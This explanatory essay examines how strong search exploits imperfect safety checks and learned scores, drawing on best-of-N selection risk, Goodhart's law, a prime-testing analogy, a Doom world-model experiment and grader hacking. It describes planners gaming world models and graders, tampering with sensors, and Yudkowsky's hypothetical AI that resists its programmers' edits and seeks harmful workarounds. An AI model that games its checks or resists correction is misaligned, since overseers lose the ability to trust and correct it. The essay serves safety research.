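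The rise with Beaver is modest for a 256-fold increase in search, and the data don't show that it would continue to 100%. When Wachi and colleagues repeated the test with a different check, ShieldGemma, the risk rose only from 12.1% to 14.8%. Even at N = 256, when both safe and unsafe responses passed, the highest-scoring unsafe response beat the highest-scoring safe one in just 35% of cases. The HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes, and the researchers do not treat its labels as ground truth.

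An average over prompts can also hide a high risk on some of them. Suppose unsafe responses have the heavier tail on a tenth of the prompts and the lighter tail on the rest. As N grows, the average risk levels off near 10%, but the system almost always returns an unsafe response on that tenth of the prompts. Wachi and colleagues prove more generally that the average risk cannot stay below the proportion of prompts with a heavier unsafe tail as N grows.

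### When a stronger search does no such harm

If the safe candidates have the heavier upper tail, a stronger search makes the system safer, and the upper bound on selection risk in Theorem 4.1 falls towards zero as N grows. For example, if one expects five safe candidates and 0.01 unsafe ones above some threshold, the selection risk is at most about 1.7%. Skywork's results followed this pattern up to N = 256. Wachi and colleagues caution that a favourable tail over the range they tested does not guarantee one at larger N, where the highest scores may belong to responses of a kind nobody has seen yet.

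Stronger search is also harmless, in a more limited sense, if no score is ever far wrong. Suppose that every candidate's score is within e of its true value. Let x be the candidate with the highest score and y the candidate with the highest true value. Then

true value of x ≥ score of x − e ≥ score of y − e ≥ true value of y − 2e

By choosing x, the planner loses at most 2e compared with the best available choice. On a ten-point scale with errors of at most a quarter of a point, the loss is at most half a point. This holds for any number of candidates and any method of finding them, including methods that use earlier scores to find later candidates.

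The condition is hard to establish, however, because the limit must apply to every candidate the search can reach, and a low average error on test cases does not show that it does. In the two-response example, the average error of the safety scores shrinks as ε does, but the error on the unsafe response stays the same size.

The bound also limits only the loss of what the score is meant to measure. In that example, the reward scores are never wrong by more than ξ, so the bound applies, but the risk still approaches 100%. The reward ignores safety and both responses have a true reward of zero, so the system loses no reward by choosing the unsafe one. The bound rules out unsafe actions only if the true value accounts for the harm they do and the true value of the best safe candidate exceeds that of every unsafe one by more than 2e. In the simulation the gap was 0.6, so if all the errors had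 been smaller than 0.3, the system would have picked a safe candidate whenever one passed.

### Goodhart's law

The general problem is much older than language models. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, remarked that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

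- *Regressional*: the measure is an imperfect guide to the goal, so choosing the highest measurement also selects for error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone.
- *Extremal*: the measure tracks the goal over the usual range, but a strong search reaches options outside that range, where the relationship is different.
- *Causal*: the measure and the goal are correlated, but raising the measure does not raise the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a reward model that learns to favour long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Selection then produces longer answers that are no better.
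- *Adversarial*: someone games the measure, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) puts it in its summary of the four. In an AI system, the model itself may do the gaming.

The simulated system is a regressional case. Nobody games the score, and its relationship to the true reward is the same at every N, but the candidate with the highest score tends to have an error in its favour. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes' rule shows how far to discount a high score. For example, if true values and independent errors are normally distributed with mean zero and variances of 4 and 1, a candidate's expected true value is 80% of its score.

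With that correction, the planner knows how much to expect, but it still makes the same choice, because taking 20% off every score doesn't change the ranking. To choose better, it would have to discount unreliable scores more heavily, and in the simulation those belong to the unsafe candidates, which the check has already failed to identify. An extreme score can help identify an unsafe candidate. A score of 2.6 in the simulation, for example, almost certainly belongs to one, because a safe candidate would need an error of nine standard deviations to reach it. But recognising this requires knowing how the errors are distributed.

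Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because tests on typical options do not reveal them. For example, a world model can forecast badly when a planner tries action sequences unlike its training data. The experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* do not cover the adversarial variant, because the models were not capable enough to manipulate the measure. The paper warns that its results may not hold for models that are.

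### How bad the top options can be

Whether strong selection is wasteful or harmful depends largely on the errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the error. They keep only the options in the top fraction α of M and let α shrink, which is much like taking the best of about 1/α candidates. They call Goodhart's law *weak* if the correlation between M and G among these top options falls to about zero, because further selection is then useless, and *strong* if the correlation turns negative, because further selection is then harmful.

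In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) define the cases mainly by what happens to the expected value of the goal. They call the law *weak* if that value stays below some level short of its maximum, and *strong* if it falls to its minimum. They add a *benign* case, in which the correlation fades but that value still rises to its maximum. The table combines results from both papers. In a power-law distribution, very large values are rare but far more common than in a normal distribution.

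| Goal | Error | Result of stronger selection |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The goal improves, then stays level |
| Normal | Normal, with smaller variance | The goal keeps improving, though the correlation fades |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | The goal improves, then falls back to the average of all options |
| Power law, with the heavier tail | Power law | The measure becomes an excellent guide |
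| Power law, with the lighter tail | Power law | The correlation among the top options turns negative |
| Exponential | Power law, largest for the worst options | The goal falls to its minimum |

The negative correlations arise because an error that follows a power law exceeds a higher threshold by more on average. If the exponent is 5, an error known to exceed 30 is 40 on average, and one known to exceed 60 is 80 on average. A poor option needs a larger error to get into the top group, so the poorest options that get in tend to have the highest measurements. In the dispute over Armstrong's siren worlds, one reader suggested that how good a world looks might track its quality overall but mislead among the best-looking worlds. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that this can happen even when the error has no connection to the goal.

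When the goal is bounded and the error follows a power law, harm can begin with fairly weak selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that a measure with a correlation of 0.99 to the goal justifies keeping the top 14% of options, but no smaller group. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. But when both the goal and the error follow power laws, they find an example in which the correlation turns negative only at around the top one in four million options.

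El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the user has already seen. The measure used to choose among algorithms underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 randomly drawn versions of the algorithm, the measure and the user's true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The version that did best on the measure scored 61,099 on it but only 986 on true satisfaction, while the best version for the user scored 56,539 on true satisfaction. They do not regard such a simple model as compelling evidence about real recommender systems.

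### Errors that depend on the option

In the first five rows of the table, the error is independent of the goal. The options that score above any threshold are then on average at least as good as the whole set, because a good option needs a smaller upward error than a bad one to clear the threshold. In the third row, for instance, strong selection is worse than moderate selection but no worse than picking at random.

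Selection does worse than a random pick only if the errors favour bad options, as they do in the last row and in the simulation by Wachi and colleagues. Majka and El-Mhamdi studied a case in which large errors go with low values of the goal. The expected value of the goal among options scoring above a high threshold m is then roughly (η/m)ᵇ⁻¹, where η is the smallest possible error and b is larger for lighter tails. With η = 1 and m = 10, this is about 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.001 for b = 4, compared with an average of 1 across all options. A lighter tail makes the result worse in this example because of how the errors depend on the goal, so knowing how heavy the error's tail is isn't enough to predict the effect of selection.

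El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the possible damage is unlimited if the goal can be arbitrarily bad. In their worst case, the error averages zero and has the same variance for every value of the goal, so two standard measures of accuracy reveal no problem. But very large errors are more common for worse options, so the expected value of the goal falls without limit as selection becomes stronger.

Researchers disagree about which case real AI systems are in. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that the strong regime is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Human preferences are complicated, so the error can grow in any respect that the measure leaves out. They also argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because that would require a mathematical description of the true goal. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*,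 measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, which is some evidence against the strong regime. But they also prove that, if errors are heavy-tailed, a language model trained on a learned reward can get an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model, even with a penalty for departing from it. They note that heavy-tailed distributions are common in practice and that future sources of reward may have them.

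These measurements make the most extreme failures less likely for the reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined. They don't rule out the failure that Wachi and colleagues describe, which can happen even with light-tailed errors if the errors are larger for unsafe candidates than for safe ones. To detect that failure, developers would have to examine the scores of safe and unsafe candidates separately. Wachi and colleagues suggest estimating whether, as N grows, high-scoring unsafe candidates start to appear before equally high-scoring safe ones. Maier and colleagues are too pessimistic if people can reliably label the candidates near the top of the ranking, since developers could then measure the risk at the N they use. Their pessimism is better justified for larger N and for actions that people cannot label at all.

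### Draws that depend on earlier scores

The theorems by Wachi and colleagues assume that the system draws its N candidates independently from one fixed distribution. They can cover a planner that draws whole sequences of actions this way, carries each out under fixed conditions or in simulation, and then selects one. They don't cover beam search or Monte Carlo tree search, which build a plan step by step and spend more effort on the branches that look promising. They also don't cover the cross-entropy method, because it fits each new distribution to the best candidates from the last one.

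Wachi and colleagues suspect, but have not shown, that such methods would amplify the check's mistakes more because they steer towards high scores. Their two-response example suggests how large the effect could be. With ε fixed at 0.001, reaching a risk of 95% takes about 3,000 draws. If two rounds of search each made the unsafe response ten times more likely, ε would rise to 0.1, and 30 more draws would be enough.

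## A worked example from testing for prime numbers

Nobody can list every unsafe plan open to a real planner, so it is hard to measure what share of its apparently safe plans are unsafe. The equivalent share is easier to measure for whole numbers, because mathematicians have counted both the primes and the non-primes that pass the Fermat test, a quick test for prime numbers. Paul Christiano, writing for the Alignment Research Center, uses this as an analogy, in which being prime stands for being safe and passing the test stands for appearing safe. In the analogy, a program searches for a large prime and uses the Fermat test to check candidates.

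### The Fermat test

A prime number is a whole number above 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself. Any other whole number above 1 is composite. The Fermat test avoids trying every possible divisor, which would take far too long for a number with hundreds of digits. To test a number n, the program picks a random smaller number a (the *base*), computes aⁿ⁻¹, and divides the result by n. If the remainder is 1, n passes. Fermat's little theorem guarantees that a prime passes for every base.

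For example, 2⁶ is 64, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7, so 7 passes with base 2. But 2¹⁴ is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 15. That proves 15 is composite without revealing any of its divisors.

A composite number can pass the test by luck. For example, 15 passes for four of its 14 possible bases (1, 4, 11 and 14), because each gives a remainder of 1. Conrad proves in *Fermat's Test* that if a number fails for even one base that shares no factor with it, then it fails for more than half of all bases. With 15, multiplying each of the four passing bases by 2, a base that fails, and taking the remainders after dividing by 15 gives 2, 8, 7 and 13, which all fail too. The same method pairs every passing base of such a number with a failing one. A composite of this kind therefore passes for all of ten random bases less than once in 1,000 times.

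### Composites that pass anyway

The proof requires one failing base that shares no factor with the number, but some composites have no such base. These are the *Carmichael numbers*, the smallest of which is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17.

One can check 561 by hand. Take any base a that is not a multiple of 3, 11 or 17. By Fermat's little theorem, a² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, a¹⁰ does so when divided by 11, and a¹⁶ when divided by 17. As *ghostbusting old factoring ideas* (2013) points out, 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560. So a⁵⁶⁰ is a power of each of these three numbers:

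a⁵⁶⁰ = (a²)²⁸⁰ = (a¹⁰)⁵⁶ = (a¹⁶)³⁵

If a number leaves a remainder of 1, so does any power of it. So a⁵⁶⁰ − 1 is a multiple of 3, 11 and 17, and therefore of 561, which means that 561 passes the test.

The multiples of 3, 11 and 17 do expose 561, and they make up 240 of its 560 bases. Christiano uses a slightly different version of the test, which checks whether aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n, and 561 passes that version for every base. The two versions differ little for many large Carmichael numbers, because few bases share a factor with them. Conrad tried 50 random bases before one exposed 13,079,177,569, and none of 100 random bases exposed 11,004,252,611,041.

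A prime passes because it has no smaller factors to cause a failure, while a Carmichael number passes because of a coincidence among its factors. The remainder is 1 in both cases, so it does not distinguish them.

### Random candidates

There are infinitely many Carmichael numbers, but they are rare. In *The Carmichael Numbers up to 10^21*, Pinch found 20,138,200 of them up to that limit by computer. *Number of primes < 10^n*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), lists 21,127,269,486,018,731,928 primes below the same limit. The table combines the two sets of counts.

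| Numbers below | Carmichael numbers | Primes | Primes per Carmichael number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 43 | 78,498 | about 1,800 |
| 10⁹ | 646 | 50,847,534 | about 79,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 105,212 | about 3.0 × 10¹³ | about 280 million |
| 10²¹ | 20,138,200 | about 2.1 × 10¹⁹ | about 1 trillion |

Suppose the program draws random numbers below 10²¹ and keeps the first one that passes with 100 random bases. Ordinary composites hardly matter, since each passes with probability below 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Even if the program tested every number in the range, the expected number of ordinary composites that pass would be less than one billionth. The unsafe share and the selection risk are therefore both at most about one in a trillion.

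With a single random base, ordinary composites do matter, but their share also shrinks as the numbers grow. In *Improved error bounds for the Fermat primality test on random inputs*, Lichtman and Pomerance (2016) proved that a random odd number that passes with one random base has a chance of being composite of at most about 1 in 10,000 for numbers up to 10⁶⁰, and about 1 in 2.3 million for numbers up to 10⁹⁰.

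### The effect of an added requirement

People usually want a prime that also meets some other requirement, just as the owner of a planner usually wants a safe action that also does a job. Christiano therefore adds a requirement, P, and supposes that primes rarely meet it but composites often do.

The effect on the odds is a single multiplication:

odds of Carmichael to prime, given P = odds without P × (frequency of P among Carmichael numbers ÷ frequency of P among primes)

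Suppose that P holds for one prime in 10¹⁵ and one Carmichael number in 100. The second factor is then 10¹³, which outweighs the initial odds of about one in a trillion. These frequencies are invented for illustration, and Christiano does not name a requirement that has them.

| Numbers below 10²¹ | Primes | Carmichael numbers | Carmichael share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | about 2.1 × 10¹⁹ | about 20 million | about 1 in a trillion |
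| Those that satisfy P | about 21,000 | about 201,000 | about 90% |

The odds are now about 10 to 1 that the program returns a Carmichael number rather than a prime, although the test is as accurate as before. The program draws random numbers and keeps the first that passes the test and satisfies P, without ranking candidates or looking for weaknesses in the test. Testing with more bases would hardly help, because many Carmichael numbers pass for nearly every base. Someone who had tried the test on random numbers for years without seeing it fail would have no warning of this.

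However, only an extreme requirement can reverse odds of a trillion to one. A mild example is the requirement that n be one more than a multiple of 16. About one prime in eight meets it, compared with four of the seven Carmichael numbers below 10,000 (561, 1,105, 1,729 and 2,465). The requirement is therefore about four or five times as common among these Carmichael numbers as among primes, but it would have to be a trillion times as common to make the two equally likely. Carmichael numbers meet it more often because n − 1 must be divisible by one less than each of the number's prime factors, and so tends to have many divisors.

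For a planner, the added requirement is that an action must accomplish the planner's task. When the task is hard to do but easy to fake, this requirement most increases the odds that an apparently safe action is unsafe, as with the increasingly skilled robber.

### Hostile candidates

In cryptography, people do sometimes choose numbers to fool the check. Many encryption systems rely on large primes, and sometimes one party supplies the prime that another uses. For instance, a messaging server may send two users' phones a number that is supposed to be prime. If the number is actually composite and the phones accept it, whoever chose it may be able to read the users' messages.

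*Prime and Prejudice* (Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues, 2018) examined how widely used software libraries handle composites made to pass primality tests. Most of the libraries used the Miller–Rabin test, which is stronger than the Fermat test and also tries one base per round. The table compares some libraries' documented error rates with the highest rates the researchers achieved using such composites. In the table, t is the number of rounds.

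| Library | Documented error rate | Highest rate on hostile composites |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL (default settings) | below 2⁻⁸⁰ | 1 in 16 |
| GNU GMP | 4⁻ᵗ | 100% for up to 15 rounds |
| LibTomCrypt | 4⁻ᵗ | 100% |
| Java 10 | below 2⁻ᵗ | 0% for numbers of at least 100 bits |

OpenSSL's documented failure rate of 2⁻⁸⁰, less than one in 10²⁴, holds for random numbers. Large random composites rarely pass even one round of testing, so OpenSSL ran fewer rounds on larger numbers to save time. But an attacker can choose which number to submit, and against chosen numbers the few remaining rounds had a failure rate of 1 in 16. Albrecht and colleagues point out that if an application silently rejects bad numbers, an attacker can keep sending them until one passes. At 1 in 16 per attempt, 50 attempts give a 96% chance of at least one success.

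The libraries with a 100% failure rate had a different fault: they used predictable bases. GNU GMP chose bases that depended only on the number under test, and LibTomCrypt drew them from a fixed list. Someone who knows the possible bases in advance can construct a composite number that passes the test with those bases, and with LibTomCrypt, extra rounds gave no protection.

The two columns also measure different things. The 2⁻⁸⁰ figure is a bound on the unsafe share, the chance that a random number is composite given that it passed, while the 1 in 16 figure is a pass rate, the chance that a given composite passes. If a hostile party sends only composites, every number that passes is composite, so the unsafe share is 100% under any test that ever passes one.

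Tests on random numbers would not have exposed these weaknesses, because every library in the earlier study did well on random inputs (Massimo and Paterson, 2020, *A Performant, Misuse-Resistant API for Primality Testing*). Experts could also misjudge which kind of input they were checking. Until 2019, OpenSSL's own code used the settings meant for random numbers to check numbers that an attacker might have supplied.

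### A test that holds for any candidate

The Miller–Rabin test checks more closely how a power comes to leave a remainder of 1 when divided by n. The program first halves n − 1 until it reaches an odd number d. It then computes the remainder of aᵈ and squares it repeatedly, taking the remainder each time. Each squaring doubles the exponent, from d back towards n − 1. A number passes if the first remainder is 1, or if any remainder before the one for aⁿ⁻¹ is n − 1.

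If n is prime, only the remainders 1 and n − 1 give 1 when squared. If x² leaves a remainder of 1, then n divides (x − 1)(x + 1), and a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors. If n is composite, some of its factors can divide x − 1 and the rest x + 1, so other values of x may also work.

With 561 and base 2, halving 560 four times gives d = 35. The remainders of 2³⁵, 2⁷⁰, 2¹⁴⁰ and 2²⁸⁰ are

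263, 166, 67, 1

Here 67 squared leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561, although 67 is neither 1 nor 560, so 561 must be composite. The product 66 × 68 is a multiple of 561 because 33 divides 66 and 17 divides 68. The Fermat test doesn't detect this because it uses only the final 1. 561 passes the Fermat test for 320 of the 560 possible bases, but passes Miller–Rabin for only 10.

Monier and Rabin proved that any odd composite passes the test for at most a quarter of bases. In the words of *Strong Pseudoprimes*, "there are not strong Carmichael numbers". If the program draws a fresh random base for each round, a composite survives t rounds with probability at most 4⁻ᵗ. This bound holds whether the composite came from a random draw, a search with an unusual requirement or an adversary who has studied the test, because the program chooses the bases after the number is fixed.

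Among numbers that pass the Fermat test, Miller–Rabin therefore acts as a *discriminator*, a procedure that distinguishes good from bad among the candidates that pass a check. It is reliable because its guarantee does not depend on where the candidate came from. However hard a planner searches, if it submits N composites, the chance that any of them passes is at most N × 4⁻ᵗ, even if it chooses each one after seeing the earlier results. With t = 64 rounds and a trillion attempts, this is about 3 in 10²⁷.

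The guarantee limits the share of composites that pass, but the chance that a passing number is composite also depends on the mix of candidates. Lichtman and Pomerance warn against assuming that a number that passes one round has at most a 1 in 4 chance of being composite. Among random odd numbers of 1,024 bits, there are about 354 composites for each prime. If a quarter of the composites passed, they would outnumber the primes by 88 to 1. Massimo and Paterson cite a bound of about one in a trillion on the true error for such numbers after a single round. With 64 rounds, the worst-case pass rate is so low that the mix matters only if nearly every candidate is composite.

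Massimo and Paterson proposed using 64 rounds on every input, so that programmers would not need to know whether an attacker might have chosen it. Generating a random 1,024-bit prime took just 35–45% longer, because most composites fail in the first round and only a prime goes through all 64. OpenSSL's developers adopted the proposal for numbers up to 2,048 bits and chose 128 rounds for larger ones.

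Massimo and Paterson also considered the Baillie-PSW test, which combines one Miller–Rabin round with a test of another kind. Java's library used it, and Albrecht and colleagues recommended it. Extensive searches have found no composite number that passes, but nobody has proved that none exists, and a heuristic argument suggests that there are infinitely many. Massimo and Paterson therefore preferred the test with a proof. Most safety checks have less support than Baillie-PSW does.

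### Where the analogy breaks down

Primality has an exact definition, and slower methods can settle any disputed case of moderate size, so developers could give a learning system as many correctly labelled primes and Carmichael numbers as it needed. They have no comparable definition of a safe action, and perhaps nobody can label the cases that matter most. The bound of a quarter comes from a theorem about every odd composite. Nobody has proved that every unsafe plan must fail some fixed share of randomly chosen inspections, and without such a proof, repeating them gives no similar guarantee.

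The 4⁻ᵗ bound also assumes that the test runs as written. An action, unlike a number, can break this assumption by interfering with the sensors, the people who inspect the results or the later operation of the check itself.

In other respects the analogy may be too pessimistic. Christiano finds it strange to imagine a system that predicts smiling faces on a camera without representing whether anyone is there. He suggests that the primality case may be possible only because being prime is like a raw fact with little internal structure, whereas a plan to fool a camera has steps that a capable predictor might have to represent. Still, a planner could come upon successful tampering without being able to recognise it, just as a program can find a Carmichael number by drawing candidates until one passes, without identifying it as a Carmichael number.

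Miller–Rabin shows that a good discriminator exists for primes, which gives some support to Christiano's hope that different mechanisms can always be distinguished. But mathematicians had the Fermat test for many years before they found the stronger tests in the 1970s. Christiano sees no obvious automatic way to get from the Fermat test to the stronger tests, which are also more complicated, so a training process that discovered the Fermat test might never discover the stronger ones.

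The one-in-a-trillion figure does not apply to AI systems, because it comes from the way prime factors combine.

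## When the search works against the check

Someone who wants to fool the Fermat test can construct a composite number that passes it instead of drawing random numbers until they find one. A planner can also reach rare errors, without any intent to deceive, by improving its candidates step by step using a score that rises as they approach something the check gets wrong.

For example, suppose a plan sets 40 switches and exactly one combination makes an unsafe plan look perfect. A random draw finds it about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. But if each correct switch raises the score a little, a planner can flip the switches one at a time, keep each flip that helps, and reach the combination in at most 40 tries.

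This kind of search gains nothing if the score stays flat until all 40 switches are right, because the score then doesn't indicate which flips help. But if a path of small improvements leads to an error, the error's rarity offers little protection. Image classifiers have many such paths. Tian and colleagues adjusted a mosaic of coloured blocks until a classifier labelled it a tabby cat with a probability of 0.99, though it looks nothing like a cat.

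Search is also more sensitive to wrongly passed actions than to wrongly rejected ones. If a check rejects a safe action, the planner can choose another, but if it passes an unsafe one, the planner can find that action and keep choosing it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry in training. The researchers trained a small language model against deliberately flawed versions of an automatic grader, while an exact grader scored every answer. Damage grew 2.3 times as steeply with errors that made the grader too generous as with errors that made it too strict. They tested only one kind of task and one training method, so the ratio may differ elsewhere.

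### Where the pressure comes from

A planner that optimises against a score creates adversarial pressure by itself. It needs no information about how the check works, because the score rewards whatever gets past the check. Training can create the same pressure more slowly. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, notes that training a policy against a verifier shifts the policy's behaviour towards cases that the verifier gets wrong. A one-time correction therefore stops holding after the next round of training.

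A proposer that aims at deception can go straight to a flaw, even if no path of small improvements leads there. Christiano points out that a planner without that aim could still hit on the very simple plan of building another agent and leaving the tampering to it. This puts a lower limit on the chance of accidental tampering, however good the sensors are. Christiano does not think this makes hardening the sensors pointless, since developers might separately handle plans that create new agents.

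Outside parties can also learn what a system rewards and exploit it, as attackers do when they submit composite numbers to cryptographic software. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) describes an attack in which someone alters a world model's input so that the model confuses one action with another, such as "stop" with "speed up". A system that relies on the model's predictions would learn the wrong behaviour.

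John Wentworth considers an even better-informed outsider in *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* ("ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge). A thief who can run the vault's own predictor can see what it forecasts and then do something else. He concludes that the problem may be impossible to solve against such a thief, even in principle. Limiting the planner's search would not help, because the thief does the searching.

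### A policy trained in an imagined game

Planning with learned world models provides the clearest evidence of pressure that comes from the planner alone. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an early example, an experiment with a version of Doom called Take Cover. The player dodges fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the game.

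The researchers recorded 10,000 games of random play and used them to train two networks. One learned to compress each frame, and the other learned to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. The researchers then trained a small controller entirely on these predictions, using an evolutionary algorithm that favoured controllers that survived longer.

In early runs, the controller found movements that kept the predicted monsters from shooting. If a fireball did start to form, the controller moved in a way that made it disappear. These movements don't work in the real game. The controller also had access to the predictor's internal state, which made it easier to find ways of manipulating the predictions.

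To make these tricks less reliable, Ha and Schmidhuber added randomness to the predictions through a setting called temperature. The table gives average survival times.

| Temperature | In the predicted game | In the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controller scored nearly perfectly in the predicted game but slightly worse than random play in the real one. This is weak evidence about search, because at a temperature of 0.10 the predicted monsters never fired, whatever the player did, so almost any controller would have scored well. The disappearing fireballs are better evidence, since the controller had to find particular movements that exploited the predictor.

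More randomness made exploitation harder, but too much made the predicted game too difficult to learn from. Ha and Schmidhuber found the best setting by trying the controllers in the real game. That is easy with Doom but much less acceptable when a bad controller could cause real harm.

### Longer searches and worse plans

Some planners exploit world models more than others. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal and colleagues compared two planners on 50 new problems in PointMaze, a simulated maze. For each plan, they measured the gap between its actual final distance from the goal and the distance the model predicted. One planner followed the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the actions most improve the prediction. Its predicted distance shrank but its actual distance did not, so the gap grew. The other planner used the cross-entropy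 method, which samples plans instead, and had practically no gap.

Tian and colleagues show that sampling does not always give this protection. They tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, and ran the current plan in a simulator after every iteration, so they could count the problems that a planner solved at some point but failed with its final plan. The table shows eight of the combinations. MPPI is another planner that samples action sequences, and CEM is the cross-entropy method.

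| Task | World model | Planner | Solved problems that the final plan failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | CEM | 64 of 122 (52%) |
| Wall | DINO-WM | MPPI | 75 of 111 (68%) |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | MPPI | 35 of 110 (32%) |
| Reacher | LeWM | CEM | 64 of 137 (47%) |
| Cube | LeWM | CEM | 25 of 152 (16%) |
| PushT | LeWM | CEM | 15 of 178 (8%) |
| PushT | DINO-WM | CEM | 0 of 46 |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | CEM | 0 of 50 |

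The cross-entropy method lost nothing on two tasks, one of which was PointMaze, where Agrawal and colleagues had found it robust. On Wall, with DINO-WM, the method's success rate peaked at 56% after 11 iterations, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. Throughout, the model predicted that the plans were improving.

This happened because the search increasingly selected for the model's errors. After 10 iterations on Wall, on average 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates also appeared in their real costs. After 20 iterations, 44% did, and the rest was the model's error.

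Failing plans were almost impossible to tell from working ones by their predictions. Tian and colleagues measured how well various scores separated the two, on a scale where 0.5 is a random guess and 1 is perfect. The predicted cost reached 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. The best of several measures of how unusual a prediction looked reached only 0.63. In all 82 cases where they could compare a failing plan with an earlier working plan for the same problem, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost.

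Errors of this kind can also disable a safety check. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) studies filters that replace a robot's proposed action with a fallback if a world model predicts danger. In one example, the model predicted that the robot would enter a failure region and then jump instantly to a safe state. Such predictions can lead the filter to rate unsafe actions as safe. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a more pessimistic filter. It compares earlier predictions with what happened, estimates how wrong the current prediction could plausibly be, and evaluates the action by the worst case in that range.

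### Repairing the predictor

One obvious fix is to keep the planner's actions within the range of the training data. On Wall, this cut the share of solved problems on which the final plan failed from 52% to 37%. It made no difference on Cube, where only 3% of the actions had been outside that range. The planner there was combining ordinary actions into sequences that the model predicted wrongly.

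Developers can also train the model on plans whose outcomes it predicted wrongly. Agrawal and colleagues ran their gradient planner's plans in a simulator, recorded what happened and added the results to the training data. After they repeated this many times, success had risen from 68% to 88% on PointMaze but stayed at 76% on PushT, where the agent pushes an object into position, and at 80% on Wall.

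Training the model on deliberately altered examples worked better. For each training example, the researchers looked for the small change to the state or action that most increased the model's error. Success rose to 92% on PushT, 96% on Wall and 98% on PointMaze. Agrawal and colleagues think it helped because the predicted cost now changed more smoothly as the actions changed, with fewer false optima where the planner could get stuck. Correcting plans the planner had already found did not have this effect.

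*Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) changes the planner instead. It blocks the gradient through the model's state inputs, so the planner can't improve its score by exploiting the model's oversensitivity to small changes in the state.

Tian and colleagues added a consistency check without changing the world model. Their world models predict one state for every five actions. A small extra network estimates the sum of those five actions from two consecutive predicted states, and the planner penalizes plans whose actions don't add up to that estimate. With this penalty, the cross-entropy method's success rate on Wall rose from 39% to 76%. MPPI's success rate on the same task, with another world model called JEPA-WM, rose from 56% to 94%.

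However, the penalty becomes part of the score that the planner optimises. With the search doubled to 60 iterations, success fell from 76% to 65% on Wall but rose from 79% to 82% on Cube. The fall on Wall could mean that the planner had begun to exploit errors in the consistency check too, but the paper does not test this.

Replanning also helps. The ordinary cross-entropy method reached 88% on Wall when each search stopped after 10 iterations and the agent could make a second plan after seeing where the first one led. But a second plan is useful only if carrying out the first had no irreversible effects.

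### Patching one flaw at a time

Developers of tests for AI agents have a similar problem with the programs that grade the agents' work. According to *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), developers usually respond to an exploit by removing the offending result and patching only that grader. The same kinds of exploit then recur in other tests, and new ones appear with every generation of models.

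In *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the former explanatory website Arbital, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explains why patching may never end. He imagines an AI system whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. When its programmers give it more computing power, it starts planning to give people heroin. They notice in time and add a large penalty for that, so it plans to use cocaine. When they ban the known drugs, it considers researching a new one. After further patches, it considers building a separate machine to give people heroin, paying people to do so, and advertising heroin so that people take it voluntarily.

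After the last patch, the system goes back to taking out the rubbish, and all seems well. It then becomes capable enough that the programmers can no longer edit it if it resists, and it finds that it could alter people's brains to make their own opiates.

Each new plan resembles the one the programmers have just banned. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains that the banned behaviour probably scored very well. Similar behaviour is likely to share whatever made it score well, and the patch removes only the part the programmers described.

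Yudkowsky expects the pattern only when three conditions hold. The system must be searching for anything that achieves its goal, and it must have too many options for the programmers to list all the similar ones. In noughts and crosses, they could check every square. The system must also lack an exact definition of what people value. A chess program doesn't need an endless series of patches to tell it which final positions are wins, because the rules define them.

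One commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* objected that people who patch today's systems know them well enough to see when a more general fix is needed. Christiano, commenting on Yudkowsky's article, doubted that anyone would build a system to maximise a goal with a list of ad hoc exceptions, because the design looks doomed. Yudkowsky replied that other designs would probably end up maximising something too.

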